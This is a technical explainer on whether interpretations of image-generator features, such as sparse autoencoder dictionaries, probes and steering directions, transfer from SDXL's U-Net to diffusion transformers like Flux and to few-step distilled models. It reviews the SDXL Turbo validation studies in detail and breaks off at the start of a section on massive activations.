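# Whether interpretations of image-generator features transfer from U-Nets to diffusion transformers and few-step generators

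## U-Nets, diffusion transformers, few-step generators and the tests applied to them

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a number of steps until a picture remains. To learn how a network does this, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They look for patterns that match something a person could name, such as a hat, a painting style or the distance from the camera to a wall.

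Most early interpretations of image-generator features come from models built around a U-Net, a denoising network that shrinks the image representation to a narrow middle and expands it again. Newer generators mostly use a diffusion transformer (DiT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens, usually at one constant resolution. Many are also trained further, through few-step distillation, to produce a picture in about one to four steps. To check whether a finding about the older networks holds in the newer ones, we need to know what changed between them and what the original test established.

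### Generation by denoising

To train a diffusion model, developers mix noise into pictures and train the network to undo the damage. With $x_0$ for the clean picture and $\epsilon$ for a sample of Gaussian noise, the mixture at time $t$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

As $t$ grows, the noise term outweighs the picture, until almost none of the picture is left. The network receives $x_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt. It is most commonly trained to estimate the noise, and its estimate $\hat\epsilon$ also gives an estimate of the clean picture, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. The sampler starts from pure noise, estimates the clean picture, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats.

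The original method took 1,000 such steps. Better samplers cut this to tens (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*), but each step is still a full pass through a large network. Many models use classifier-free guidance, which doubles the computation by running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two results so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

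### One prompt through SDXL

SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL), which Stability AI released in 2023, uses two CLIP text encoders to turn a prompt such as "a blue teapot on a wooden table" into a sequence of vectors with 2,048 numbers each (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). CLIP encoders are networks trained to match captions with pictures. They are frozen in SDXL, so the vectors stay the same throughout generation. The image-generating network also receives a single vector that summarizes the prompt, along with the time $t$.

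SDXL works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which an autoencoder turns into pixels at the end. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the latent is a grid of 128 by 128 positions. On the down path, this grid first goes through convolutional layers, which combine each position with its neighbours. The network then halves the grid to 64 by 64 and again to 32 by 32. At these two sizes it also uses transformer blocks, with two layers per block at 64 by 64 and ten at 32 by 32. After the bottleneck, the up path enlarges the grid back to 128 by 128. Skip connections carry feature maps from the down path directly to the matching level of the up path, so fine detail does not have to pass through the bottleneck.

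The prompt enters through cross-attention. Each image position produces a query, each prompt vector produces a key and a value, and the image position receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches the keys:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The position where the teapot is forming can in this way take up "blue". Nothing flows back, and the vector for "teapot" is identical in every block and at every step. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, count 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention in SDXL Turbo, the distilled version of SDXL. Each of them adds an update to the residual stream, the running vector for each image position:

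$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \mathcal{T}(D^{\text{in}}, c)_{ij},$$

where $c$ stands for the prompt vectors and $i,j$ for the position.

A U-Net of this kind contains many transformer blocks, so attention alone does not distinguish newer models from it. Podell and colleagues deliberately moved most of the transformer computation to the lower levels of the U. Bottleneck resolution also varies among U-Nets. SDXL drops one of the downsampling levels used in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, so its bottleneck has the same resolution as the level just before it. This difference matters for work on h-space, which treats the bottleneck activations as a space of directions for editing images.

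### The same prompt through Flux

Black Forest Labs released Flux (FLUX.1) in August 2024 without a technical paper. Greenberg (2025) reconstructed its architecture from the public code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. The developers' later account in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) agrees with the reconstruction on the main points.

For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid. Flux groups the grid positions into two-by-two patches, which gives 1,024 image tokens, and a linear layer turns each patch into a vector of 3,072 numbers. T5, a language model trained only on text, turns the prompt into 512 token vectors, which another linear layer maps to 3,072 numbers each. A CLIP encoder produces a single vector for the whole prompt, and Flux adds this to an embedding of the time $t$ to form a conditioning vector $c$.

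The conditioning vector acts through adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN). For a hidden vector $h$ with mean $\mu(h)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(h)$, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, write it as

$$\text{AdaLN}(h \mid c) = \gamma(c) \odot \frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta(c).$$

The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ depend on $c$ and are the same for every position in a stream, so changing the timestep rescales whole channels across the picture. Pham and colleagues contrast this global control with U-Nets, where conditions enter at several spatial scales. They mostly study models that take a class label instead of a sentence, whereas in Flux the prompt's details enter mainly through the T5 tokens.

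These tokens first pass through 19 double-stream blocks. Such a block has separate weights for text and image, but it joins the two sequences for the attention operation, so image tokens draw on text tokens and text tokens draw on image tokens. Each stream then goes through its own multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on every token separately. In the notation of Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, a token in stream $s$ of block $\ell$ changes as

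$$x_{\text{post}}^{(\ell,s)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,s)} + g^{(\ell,s)} \odot \text{MLP}^{(\ell,s)}\!\left(\text{AdaLN}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,s)}\big)\right),$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the token after attention and the gate $g$ again comes from the conditioning vector. After this, 38 single-stream blocks process text and image as one sequence with one set of weights, computing attention and MLP side by side from the same input. At the end Flux discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

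In Flux, the word "teapot" starts as a fixed T5 vector, but every block updates that vector, partly with information from the image tokens. The image tokens differ at each denoising step, so the text vectors deep in the network differ too. A direction found in Flux's text tokens may therefore represent the emerging picture as much as the prompt. The image side keeps 1,024 tokens of width 3,072 from the first block to the last, without a U-Net's downsampling, narrow middle or long skip connections.

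Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) introduced this design, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT), with Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, arguing that a fixed text representation is not ideal. Not every text-to-image diffusion transformer uses it. PixArt-α, for example, adds cross-attention blocks to the original DiT (*DyDiT++*, 2025), so its prompt vectors stay out of the image stream, much as SDXL's do. The U-Net can therefore be replaced with a transformer while the text tokens stay fixed.

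Flux also has a different prediction target. Its training mixes image and noise linearly, $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x$. Given the input, the velocity carries the same information as the noise, since $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$. But the network's last layer still has to produce a different quantity, which can affect what a probe finds there.

### What distillation changes

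Few-step distillation trains a student model to make pictures comparable to those of a finished model, the teacher, in far fewer passes. Methods differ in what the student has to match. Step distillation trains the student to reproduce two teacher steps in one, then repeats the procedure with the student as the new teacher. Consistency distillation trains the student to map every point on a teacher's path from noise to picture to the same clean endpoint. Adversarial distillation uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell the student's output from real pictures or from the teacher's. Score distillation compares the distribution of the student's pictures, after fresh noise is added, with the teacher's. Mao and colleagues treat these methods as one family and note that training takes far less compute when the student starts from the teacher than when it starts from scratch.

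In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) started the student model, SDXL Turbo, from the weights of a pretrained U-Net and trained it at four noise levels, one of them pure noise. A smaller student with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 layout collapsed when it started from random weights instead. Its FID, a distance between generated and real pictures where lower is better, was 293.6, compared with 20.6 when it started from pretrained weights. The training loss has two terms. For one, a discriminator scores the student's pictures, and for the other, a frozen teacher denoises noised copies of them to supply a target. Both terms apply to the student's output and don't directly constrain its hidden activations, so any remaining likeness between its hidden layers and those of the pretrained U-Net comes from the shared starting weights, to the extent that later training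 leaves them unchanged.

*SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that an adversarial loss alone does not force a student model to follow the teacher's path from noise to image. The student can therefore produce a different image from the same noise and prompt, which makes it harder to compare the two models' activations position by position.

Distillation often builds guidance into the model as well. SDXL Turbo runs without classifier-free guidance, so it makes one pass per step where SDXL makes two. When Surkov and colleagues moved their interventions from SDXL Turbo to SDXL, adding a direction in both passes made the effects counteract each other, so they added it in the pass with the prompt and subtracted it in the pass without.

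Distillation into a few-step generator usually preserves the network layout, the autoencoder and the text encoder. The student's starting weights determine its layout, so it can differ from the teacher's. Sauer and colleagues, for example, also trained a student with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 layout using SDXL as the teacher, and its FID was only slightly worse (21.3).

Greenberg describes Flux Schnell as a step-distilled student of Flux Pro, and Flux Dev as a guidance-distilled one. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dev needs only one pass per step but still takes at least 20 steps. Dev is therefore distilled but not a few-step model. Because Black Forest Labs has not released Pro's weights, outsiders can compare Schnell with Dev but not with Pro.

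Two other few-step transformers in this literature are SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. According to *Image-Free Timestep Distillation via Continuous-Time Consistency with Trajectory-Sampled Pairs* (2025), SANA-Sprint is the distilled form of SANA, which uses a highly compressed latent and linear attention that takes less compute than standard attention. AMD distilled Nitro-1-PixArt, a one-step model, from a member of the PixArt family.

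| Model | Denoising network | Distilled from | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | U-Net with transformer blocks inside | SDXL | 1–4 |
| Flux Schnell | MMDiT, double-stream then single-stream blocks | Flux Pro | 1–4 |
| SANA-Sprint | DiT with linear attention | SANA | 1–4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | DiT with cross-attention to the text | PixArt | 1 |

Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, which the table lists as a U-Net but which is also a few-step generator. Some of the best-known evidence about U-Nets therefore came from a few-step model from the beginning, and research did not simply progress from slow U-Nets to fast transformers.

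### Dictionaries, probes and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The idea behind it is that single channels often respond to several unrelated things at once, while suitable combinations of channels may respond to one. For an activation $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$ at one image position, the encoder computes $n$ coefficients,

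$$s = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f_i .$$

The columns $f_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, usually called features. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$, often with an extra term to discourage dead features, which never or almost never become active. The best dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues have $d = 1{,}280$, $n = 5{,}120$ and $k = 160$, so at most 160 of 5,120 directions describe any one position. Training uses no labels, and a person or a language model names the features afterwards.

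The usual score for the reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that $\hat h$ reproduces. It rises with $k$ and with the size of the dictionary, so a score is hard to interpret without both. Definitions also differ. Shabalin and colleagues report one measure based on squared error and another based on squared correlation, which does not penalize errors of scale. When a few channels are far larger than the rest, as with the massive activations of diffusion transformers, a dictionary can reproduce most of the variance even if nearly all its features are dead.

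Researchers normally name a feature by looking at the pictures on which it is most active. If those pictures all show hats, the feature is active on at least some hats, but it may also be weakly active on many other things, or inactive on most hats. Surkov and colleagues call the first problem a lack of specificity and the second a lack of sensitivity. They measure both properties jointly with causality by moving features from one picture's generation into another's.

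Linear probes test for a property that the researcher picks in advance, such as the depth of the scene at each position. The researcher keeps the network frozen, fits $\hat y = w^\top h + b$ to predict the property from a layer's activations $h$, and measures the error on images that were not used for fitting. A successful probe shows that the property is linearly decodable from that layer at that timestep, but not that the network uses it. The noisy input may already allow a fair guess, so a probe needs a baseline on the input or on an untrained network. Differences in width also complicate comparisons between models. A probe on Flux has 3,072 weights per output, compared with 1,280 for a probe on SDXL's lowest level, which gives the Flux probe more capacity to fit the data.

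Steering intervenes. In the form that Surkov and colleagues use, the update $\Delta D_{ij}$ of a block becomes

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij} f ,$$

with $A$ setting the strength at each position, so one can add the "hat" direction over a person's head and leave the rest of the picture alone. If a hat appears, the direction has a causal effect on the output under that intervention, which neither top-activating pictures nor probes can show. One may still doubt that the model uses the direction in this way by itself, because a strong push can move activations to values that never occur in ordinary generation. Subtracting a feature where it is naturally active is closer to a test of that. Failure is hard to read in any case. The strength may be wrong, the block may come too late, or the prompt may not suit. Shabalin and colleagues found that steering in Flux worked when the prompt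 was already related to the feature.

Judging the pictures also needs care. Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that scores edits automatically, while Mazur and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of pictures without knowing how each was produced.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

A claim that a result transfers from SDXL to Flux may mean one of three things. The first is direct reuse, where a dictionary, probe, direction or adapter (a small set of extra weights) from one model works on another without further training. Surkov and colleagues applied dictionaries from one-step SDXL Turbo to the 20-step process of SDXL and found that explained variance stayed high. The second is replication by retraining, where a new dictionary or probe, trained on the second model, passes the same tests. A new SAE for Flux Schnell can provide this kind of evidence. The third is that the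 same conclusion holds in both models, regardless of the tools used to establish it. Mazur and colleagues found that computation in Flux Schnell shifts from the prompt to the image over the denoising steps. They found the same result in Flux Dev and a shift in the same direction in Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium.

A retrained dictionary may be just as interpretable as the old one but show that the blocks divide the work differently, in which case the method transfers without the conclusion. Failure to reuse the old dictionary directly is even weaker evidence about what the second model represents. If we shuffle the order of the channels in a transformer's residual stream, and shuffle all its weight matrices to match, the new network makes exactly the same pictures and still represents everything the old one did. The old dictionary is useless on it, though, because every direction puts its weight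 on the wrong channels. There is no reason to expect channels to match between separate training runs. A student that starts from its teacher's weights also starts with its teacher's channel order, which makes it the most promising case for direct reuse.

An SDXL dictionary cannot be applied directly to Flux activations, because its encoder matrix has 5,120 rows and 1,280 columns, while a Flux activation vector $h$ has length 3,072. One could learn a linear map $M$ from $\mathbb{R}^{3072}$ to $\mathbb{R}^{1280}$ and apply the dictionary to $Mh$. Fitting $M$ requires pairs of activations that ought to correspond, but the two models generate different images from the same prompt. Feeding both models noised copies of the same photograph would help, but one would still have to match a 32 by 32 grid of tokens with a 16 by 16 grid, choose timesteps with similar amounts of noise, and pick a layer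 in each model. The experiment would also no longer test direct reuse, since $M$ has about 3.9 million free parameters and might be partly responsible if the dictionary worked.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which avoids applying one model's dictionary to the other. It has one shared set of coefficients and a separate decoder for each model, so some features are common to both models and others are specific to one. Shabalin and colleagues propose using a crosscoder on Flux Dev and Flux Schnell to find features unique to step-distilled models. The two models have the same width, so their layers are straightforward to pair.

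### What else differs between SDXL and Flux

If a feature or a division of labour appears in SDXL Turbo but not in Flux Schnell, the transformer may not be the cause, because nearly everything else differs too. The two models were distilled from different teachers. SDXL predicts noise, while Flux predicts velocity. SDXL uses two CLIP text encoders, and Flux uses T5 and one CLIP encoder. Text encoders also vary among transformers, and Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model, as *DiTailed* (2026) notes. SDXL's U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters and its latents have 4 channels, compared with 12 billion parameters and 16 channels for Flux. Podell and colleagues trained SDXL on an internal dataset, and Black Forest Labs has not disclosed what it used for Flux. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that the big labs generally withhold this information, so training data may remain the confound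 that outside researchers cannot remove.

The experiments also differ in the activations and generation settings they use. Surkov and colleagues trained their SDXL Turbo dictionaries on the updates that transformer blocks add to the residual stream. Shabalin and colleagues used Flux's residual stream, mostly from single-step generations at 256 by 256 pixels. Mazur and colleagues used the MLPs of Flux's double-stream blocks, over four steps at 512 by 512. The residual stream is a running total of updates and can contain things that no single block contributed, so dictionaries trained on these different activations might disagree even inside one model.

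Some pairs of models are more closely matched. SDXL Turbo uses the same weights for one step as for four, so only the number of steps differs. SDXL and SDXL Turbo have the same layout and text encoders but different weights, step counts and guidance. Flux Dev and Flux Schnell have the same layout and teacher but were distilled differently. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium are both MMDiTs, but the latter has 24 double-stream blocks and no single-stream ones. No two of these models differ only in whether they use a U-Net or a transformer.

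Developers who train models from scratch can better isolate how the prediction target affects features. Esser and colleagues compared 61 combinations of prediction target, noise schedule and timestep weighting while holding the architecture, data and optimiser fixed. A straight-line model with more training at intermediate noise levels ranked best overall, with an average rank of 1.54, against 2.88 for the best noise-prediction variant. They measured image quality and how well the images matched the prompts. Fitting a probe or a dictionary to each of the same models would show the effect of the target alone on the features.

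## How sparse features were validated in SDXL Turbo's U-Net

To judge whether sparse features carry over to Flux, we need to know how well they worked in SDXL Turbo's U-Net, where researchers first tested them. Surkov and colleagues presented their SDXL Turbo study at NeurIPS 2025 and describe it as the first to use sparse autoencoders to interpret text-to-image diffusion models. The study includes a benchmark for editing pictures with groups of features and smaller tests of what single features mean. The benchmark provides stronger evidence than the smaller tests, and a study of another model could reproduce one result without the other.

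### A dictionary for each block's contribution

Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo for a single step on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a public collection of machine-written captions for web images. The blocks they studied work on a 16 by 16 grid, so each block produced 256 vectors per image and 384 million in total. They trained a separate SAE for each block and used it at all positions.

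These vectors are the blocks' updates. Surkov and colleagues chose updates over the full residual stream because they wanted to know what each block contributes. If an early block adds information representing "dog" to the stream at one position, that information remains in the total as later blocks add their own updates. An SAE trained on the stream after a later block could then find a dog feature even if that block added nothing related to dogs. Subtracting the block's input from its output leaves only what the block added.

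Dictionaries trained on block updates miss information that a block reads but does not change, such as position in the image. SDXL Turbo has no positional encodings for its feature maps, yet linear probes on the inputs to the four blocks recovered a vector's row and column with 96% to 99% accuracy on held-out data. The inputs therefore contain position, but the updates may not. An update also sums the outputs of ten transformer layers, each with self-attention, cross-attention and an MLP, so we can assign a feature to a block but not to a layer inside it.

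Surkov and colleagues chose four of the eleven transformer blocks by removing each block's update in turn and looking at the resulting pictures for five prompts. The four with the largest effects were down.2.1, late on the down path; mid.0, in the bottleneck; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, at the start of the up path. They later measured the effect on 20 prompts with LPIPS, a distance between two pictures based on the responses of an image-recognition network, which is zero for identical pictures. Removing one of these four blocks gave scores between 0.35 and 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the next most influential transformer block. However, three convolutional blocks scored above 0.7. They lie at the two ends of the U, where SDXL has no transformer blocks. The dictionaries therefore cover the most influential transformer blocks but leave out some layers with more influence. The researchers call those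 layers a promising direction for future work.

The experiments vary $k$, the number of features allowed to be active at one position, from 5 to 160. With 5,120 features and $k = 10$, the reconstruction reproduces 74% of the variance for down.2.1 and 59% for mid.0. Doubling $k$ raises these figures to 79% and 67%. No features were dead at the end of training, meaning that none had stayed inactive over the last 10 million examples. An extra loss term, with a weight of 1/32, discourages dead features by using up to 256 of them to produce a separate reconstruction, so that they still receive a training signal.

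Explained variance can understate how much a reconstruction changes the image. When Surkov and colleagues replaced the update of down.2.1 with its $k = 10$ reconstruction, which explained three quarters of the variance, the images changed by 0.26 on LPIPS. Removing the block entirely changed them by 0.51, about twice as much, though the two figures come from different prompts. For their edits, they keep the original update and add or subtract feature directions, so the reconstruction error does not affect the result.

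### Turning a bunny into a pig

Their editing benchmark, RIEBench, uses prompts from PIEBench, an existing benchmark for prompt-based editing. One pair is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The task is to generate an image from the bunny prompt but make it look more like the pig by changing only the model's activations.

SDXL Turbo first generates both pictures in four steps while the researchers record the activations. Since both pictures start from the same noise and their prompts differ in one word, most of the difference between their activations should come from the change of animal. Grounded SAM2, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, then outlines the bunny in one picture and the pig in the other.

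The next step is to choose features. For each feature $\rho$, the method averages the SAE coefficient over the denoising steps and over the positions inside the outline. This gives $s^{\text{src}}_\rho$ for the pig, the source of the edit, and $s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho$ for the bunny, the target. The feature's score is

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{src}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{src}}_{\rho'}} - \frac{s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{tgt}}_{\rho'}} .$$

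The denominators turn each value into a share of all feature activity in that block and outline. In a made-up example, a snout feature that accounts for 3% of the activity in the pig and 0.2% in the bunny scores 0.028. A long-ear feature with 0.1% in the pig and 4% in the bunny scores −0.039. A big-eye feature with 2% in both scores zero and is not used in the edit. The 20,480 scores from all four blocks go into a single ranking.

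SDXL Turbo then generates the bunny prompt again from the same noise. During this run, the method adds the top-ranked features inside the pig's outline, at the strength they had in the pig run, and subtracts the bottom-ranked ones inside the bunny's outline. Every position inside an outline receives the same vector, so the edit doesn't specify where the snout belongs. Surkov and colleagues moved 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 features at a time and scaled them by 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

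They scored each edited picture in two ways. Its CLIP similarity to the pig prompt should go up, and its LPIPS distance from the unedited bunny should stay low. An edit that ruins the picture can't do well on both. But LPIPS also counts the intended change from bunny to pig, and it doesn't separate the animal from the background. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing methods at the same LPIPS, and the benchmark sets no threshold for a successful edit. *CASL* (2026), which trains sparse latents to match labelled concepts, proposes a single measure, the Editing Precision Ratio, which combines specificity to the concept with preservation of unrelated attributes.

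### Comparison with neurons and plain steering

Surkov and colleagues ran the same edits with two other methods. One moves individual neurons, chosen from the 204,800 in the MLPs inside the four blocks. The other, which they call steering, adds the average update from inside the pig's outline and subtracts the average from inside the bunny's, without using a dictionary. The benchmark has 296 examples across nine categories of edit.

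| Edit | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Neurons ahead when the picture changes a lot |
| Add object | 27 | All three methods similar |
| Delete object | 43 | All three methods similar |
| Change content | 21 | SAE features and steering ahead of neurons |
| Change pose | 20 | No method works well |
| Change colour | 30 | SAE features and steering ahead of neurons |
| Change material | 26 | SAE features and steering ahead of neurons |
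| Change background | 46 | All three methods similar |
| Change style | 47 | SAE features and steering ahead of neurons |

Surkov and colleagues summarise this as showing no significant difference in most categories, but they list five of the nine as exceptions and don't name a statistical test. Changing a bunny to a pig falls under "change object", the only category where neurons do better.

Pose edits probably fail because RIEBench applies one constant vector to the whole outline, while making a lying dog jump requires the legs, body and head to each change differently. The result is therefore weak evidence that SDXL Turbo has no pose features. The researchers also describe a frequent failure in deletion edits, where the deleted object reappears elsewhere in the picture, and give the example of trying to remove headphones from a cat. The prompt still includes headphones and the edit only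 covers their original location, so the rest of the network can still draw them elsewhere.

The main advantage that Surkov and colleagues claim for SAE features over neurons is that edits need fewer of them. Their edits used 40 to 640 features, compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, which is 320 times as many at each setting. Part of this gap arises because an SAE feature describes the combined output of ten layers, while a neuron belongs to one layer, and there are ten times as many neurons as features to begin with. The smallest SAE edit uses 0.2% of the available features, while the smallest neuron edit uses 6% of the neurons and the largest uses all of them. Measured this way, neuron edits still use a share 32 times as large at each setting.

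Steering, the harder comparison for the SAE, does about as well as SAE features across the categories, and Surkov and colleagues call it highly effective. They also point out that the SAE edit approaches the steering edit as more features are moved, apart from the reconstruction error. This is true by definition, since the sum over all the features is the reconstructed update. So the benchmark can't show that editing images requires a dictionary. It does show that a small part of the dictionary holds most of what steering uses, and a researcher can inspect 40 directions one by one but can't do this with a single averaged vector. SAEs have done worse against other methods in language models. *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, reports that even simple baselines outperform them.

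### Captions and tests for single features

RIEBench moves features in groups and chooses them separately for each pair of pictures, so it doesn't test whether a single feature, such as feature 4,977, means the same thing everywhere. To test that, Surkov and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, caption features in at most 15 words. For each feature, they showed it several pictures on which the feature was inactive, then pictures with rising activation, and finally the five with the highest activation. They paired each picture on which the feature was active with a copy that masked the inactive regions.

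The captions were good enough to use only for down.2.1, whose features have strong effects on the picture. Some captions are concrete ("Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses") and some are vague ("Handling or manipulating various objects"). Even a clear feature can get several names. GPT-4o called feature 1 of down.2.1 "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs". EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, calls it "kitchen islands", and Surkov and colleagues call it "kitchen tables" in their conference slides. All three names fit the pictures that activate the feature most strongly, but only the first implies that it would also activate on a luxury kitchen without an island or a table.

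To measure how specific each feature is, Surkov and colleagues drew ten pictures at random from the top 5% of those that activate it and averaged the CLIP similarity over all pairs. Random pictures score 0.57 on this measure, compared with 0.89 for pictures generated from the same prompt.

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
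| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The comparison for down.2.1 also included principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and scored between 0.58 and 0.66. SAE features are more specific than the alternatives, though only slightly in mid.0. The score may understate how specific mid.0's features are, because CLIP compares whole pictures. One mid.0 feature is active on the lower right part of faces, and pictures that share it can differ in every other way. The test also covers only strong activations, so it can't detect whether a feature is weakly active on unrelated pictures.

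The captions for down.2.1 have a CLIP similarity of 0.21 with the top pictures. Random pictures score 0.12, and pictures that SDXL Turbo generates from the captions score 0.25, which serves as an upper bound.

To test causality, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with one feature:

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_\rho f_\rho .$$

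Here $\mu_\rho$ is the feature's average value when it is active, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. The factor $k$ compensates for switching off the other features. The resulting pictures match the feature's caption with a similarity of 0.19, close to the 0.21 of the top pictures. GPT-4o had not seen these pictures when it wrote the captions, so the agreement is evidence that the features of down.2.1 cause what their captions describe. The appendix doesn't give the score of an empty-prompt picture with no feature switched on, which would make the agreement easier to interpret. The factor $k$ also makes the feature far stronger than in ordinary generation, ten times its usual value for a dictionary with $k = 10$.

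Another experiment starts from features that are active anyway and rescales them:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S^{\rho}_{ij} f_\rho ,$$

where $S^\rho_{ij}$ is the feature's own coefficient at each position. In a film-style picture of a sloth professor who attends a barbecue in a tuxedo, turning down one feature of down.2.1 removes the light chains in the background, and turning down another removes the umbrellas. Surkov and colleagues describe this as turning the features off. Setting $\beta = -1$ would do exactly that, but their pictures use $\beta = -6$ for this block and $-16$ for mid.0. At $-6$, the feature's coefficient becomes minus five times its natural value, and SAE coefficients are never negative in ordinary generation. The pictures show that the direction controls the light chains, but not that the model would fail to draw them without it.

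Sensitivity is the weakest of the three properties. For each caption, Surkov and colleagues found the 100 most similar prompts in LAION-COCO, generated the pictures and checked whether the feature was active. On average, it was active somewhere in 60% of them, compared with 6% for random prompts. When they required activity on at least a tenth of the picture, the figures fell to 40% and 0.3%. Features varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around the 60% average. To explain the misses, Surkov and colleagues suggest that some captions are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. The TopK rule may also contribute, since it sets a feature that fits the picture to zero whenever $k$ other features fit better. An inactive "sunglasses" feature is therefore not reliable evidence that a picture contains no sunglasses.

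### The correction for guided models

Adding a feature takes more care in SDXL, whose classifier-free guidance combines the noise estimate made with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and the one made without it, $\epsilon_u$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_u + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u), \qquad w > 1 .$$

Suppose that adding a feature changes the output of either pass by the same small amount $\delta$. If we add it in both passes, the difference in brackets stays the same and $\hat\epsilon$ changes only by $\delta$. If we add it in the prompted pass alone, $\hat\epsilon$ changes by $w\delta$. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other gives

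$$w\delta + (w-1)\delta = (2w-1)\,\delta .$$

At $w = 5$, the three options produce changes of $\delta$, $5\delta$ and $9\delta$. Guidance also multiplies the prompt's effect by five, so the prompt can easily outweigh a feature added in both passes.

The real effects in the two passes won't be equal, but the calculation agrees with what Surkov and colleagues saw when they added a tiger-texture feature in SDXL. Adding the feature in both passes produced no tiger texture, even at twice the strength they used for the other options. Adding it only in the prompted pass did produce the texture, and using opposite signs in the two passes worked best. They show this for one feature and judge the results by eye.

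This correction matters when a test moves from a guidance-free student to a guided model. Without it, a feature that works in SDXL Turbo can appear to do nothing in SDXL, and a researcher might conclude that the two models represent the concept differently when the discrepancy comes only from how guidance is calculated. With the correction, the same nominal strength has a much larger effect in SDXL than in SDXL Turbo, so the strength needed for a visible edit can't be used to compare how much each model responds to the feature. Flux Dev avoids the problem because its guidance is distilled into a single pass.

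### The examples behind the scores

Surkov and colleagues chose RIEBench's 296 examples by checking 450 candidate pairs by hand, the first 50 in each category. They generated both pictures in each pair from a fixed seed and kept the pair if the relevant visual features were all present and the segmentation outlines covered those features and nothing else. The check used only unedited pictures, so it shouldn't favour SAE features over neurons or steering. But it limits the results to prompts that SDXL Turbo already draws correctly and to objects that a segmentation model can isolate. It also removed far more pairs from some categories than others, keeping 47 of 50 style edits but only 20 pose edits and 21 content edits. A repeat on Flux has to start from pictures that Flux generates, and a different set of pairs may pass the check, so a difference in score between the two models could come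 partly from the examples.

The benchmark and the single-feature tests also seem to use different dictionaries. RIEBench uses SAEs with $k = 160$, while the appendix's case studies use earlier SAEs with $k = 10$. We can therefore be fairly confident that, in SDXL Turbo, a few hundred directions from four blocks are enough to make many local edits, and that single features of down.2.1 tend to cause what their captions describe. But Surkov and colleagues have not shown that a person could name the features used for the edits in RIEBench.

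## Massive activations in diffusion transformers and their effect on probes and dictionaries

Surkov and colleagues had no dead features when they trained their dictionaries on SDXL Turbo. When Shabalin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Flux Schnell's residual stream without rescaling it first, more than 99% of the features were dead. The likely cause is that a few channels have values far larger than the rest, known as massive activations. These channels also distort cosine similarity, the usual way to compare the features of two image patches. A researcher who works with raw activations can therefore mistake the effect of these large values for evidence that a diffusion transformer represents less than a U-Net does.

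### A few channels, large at every position

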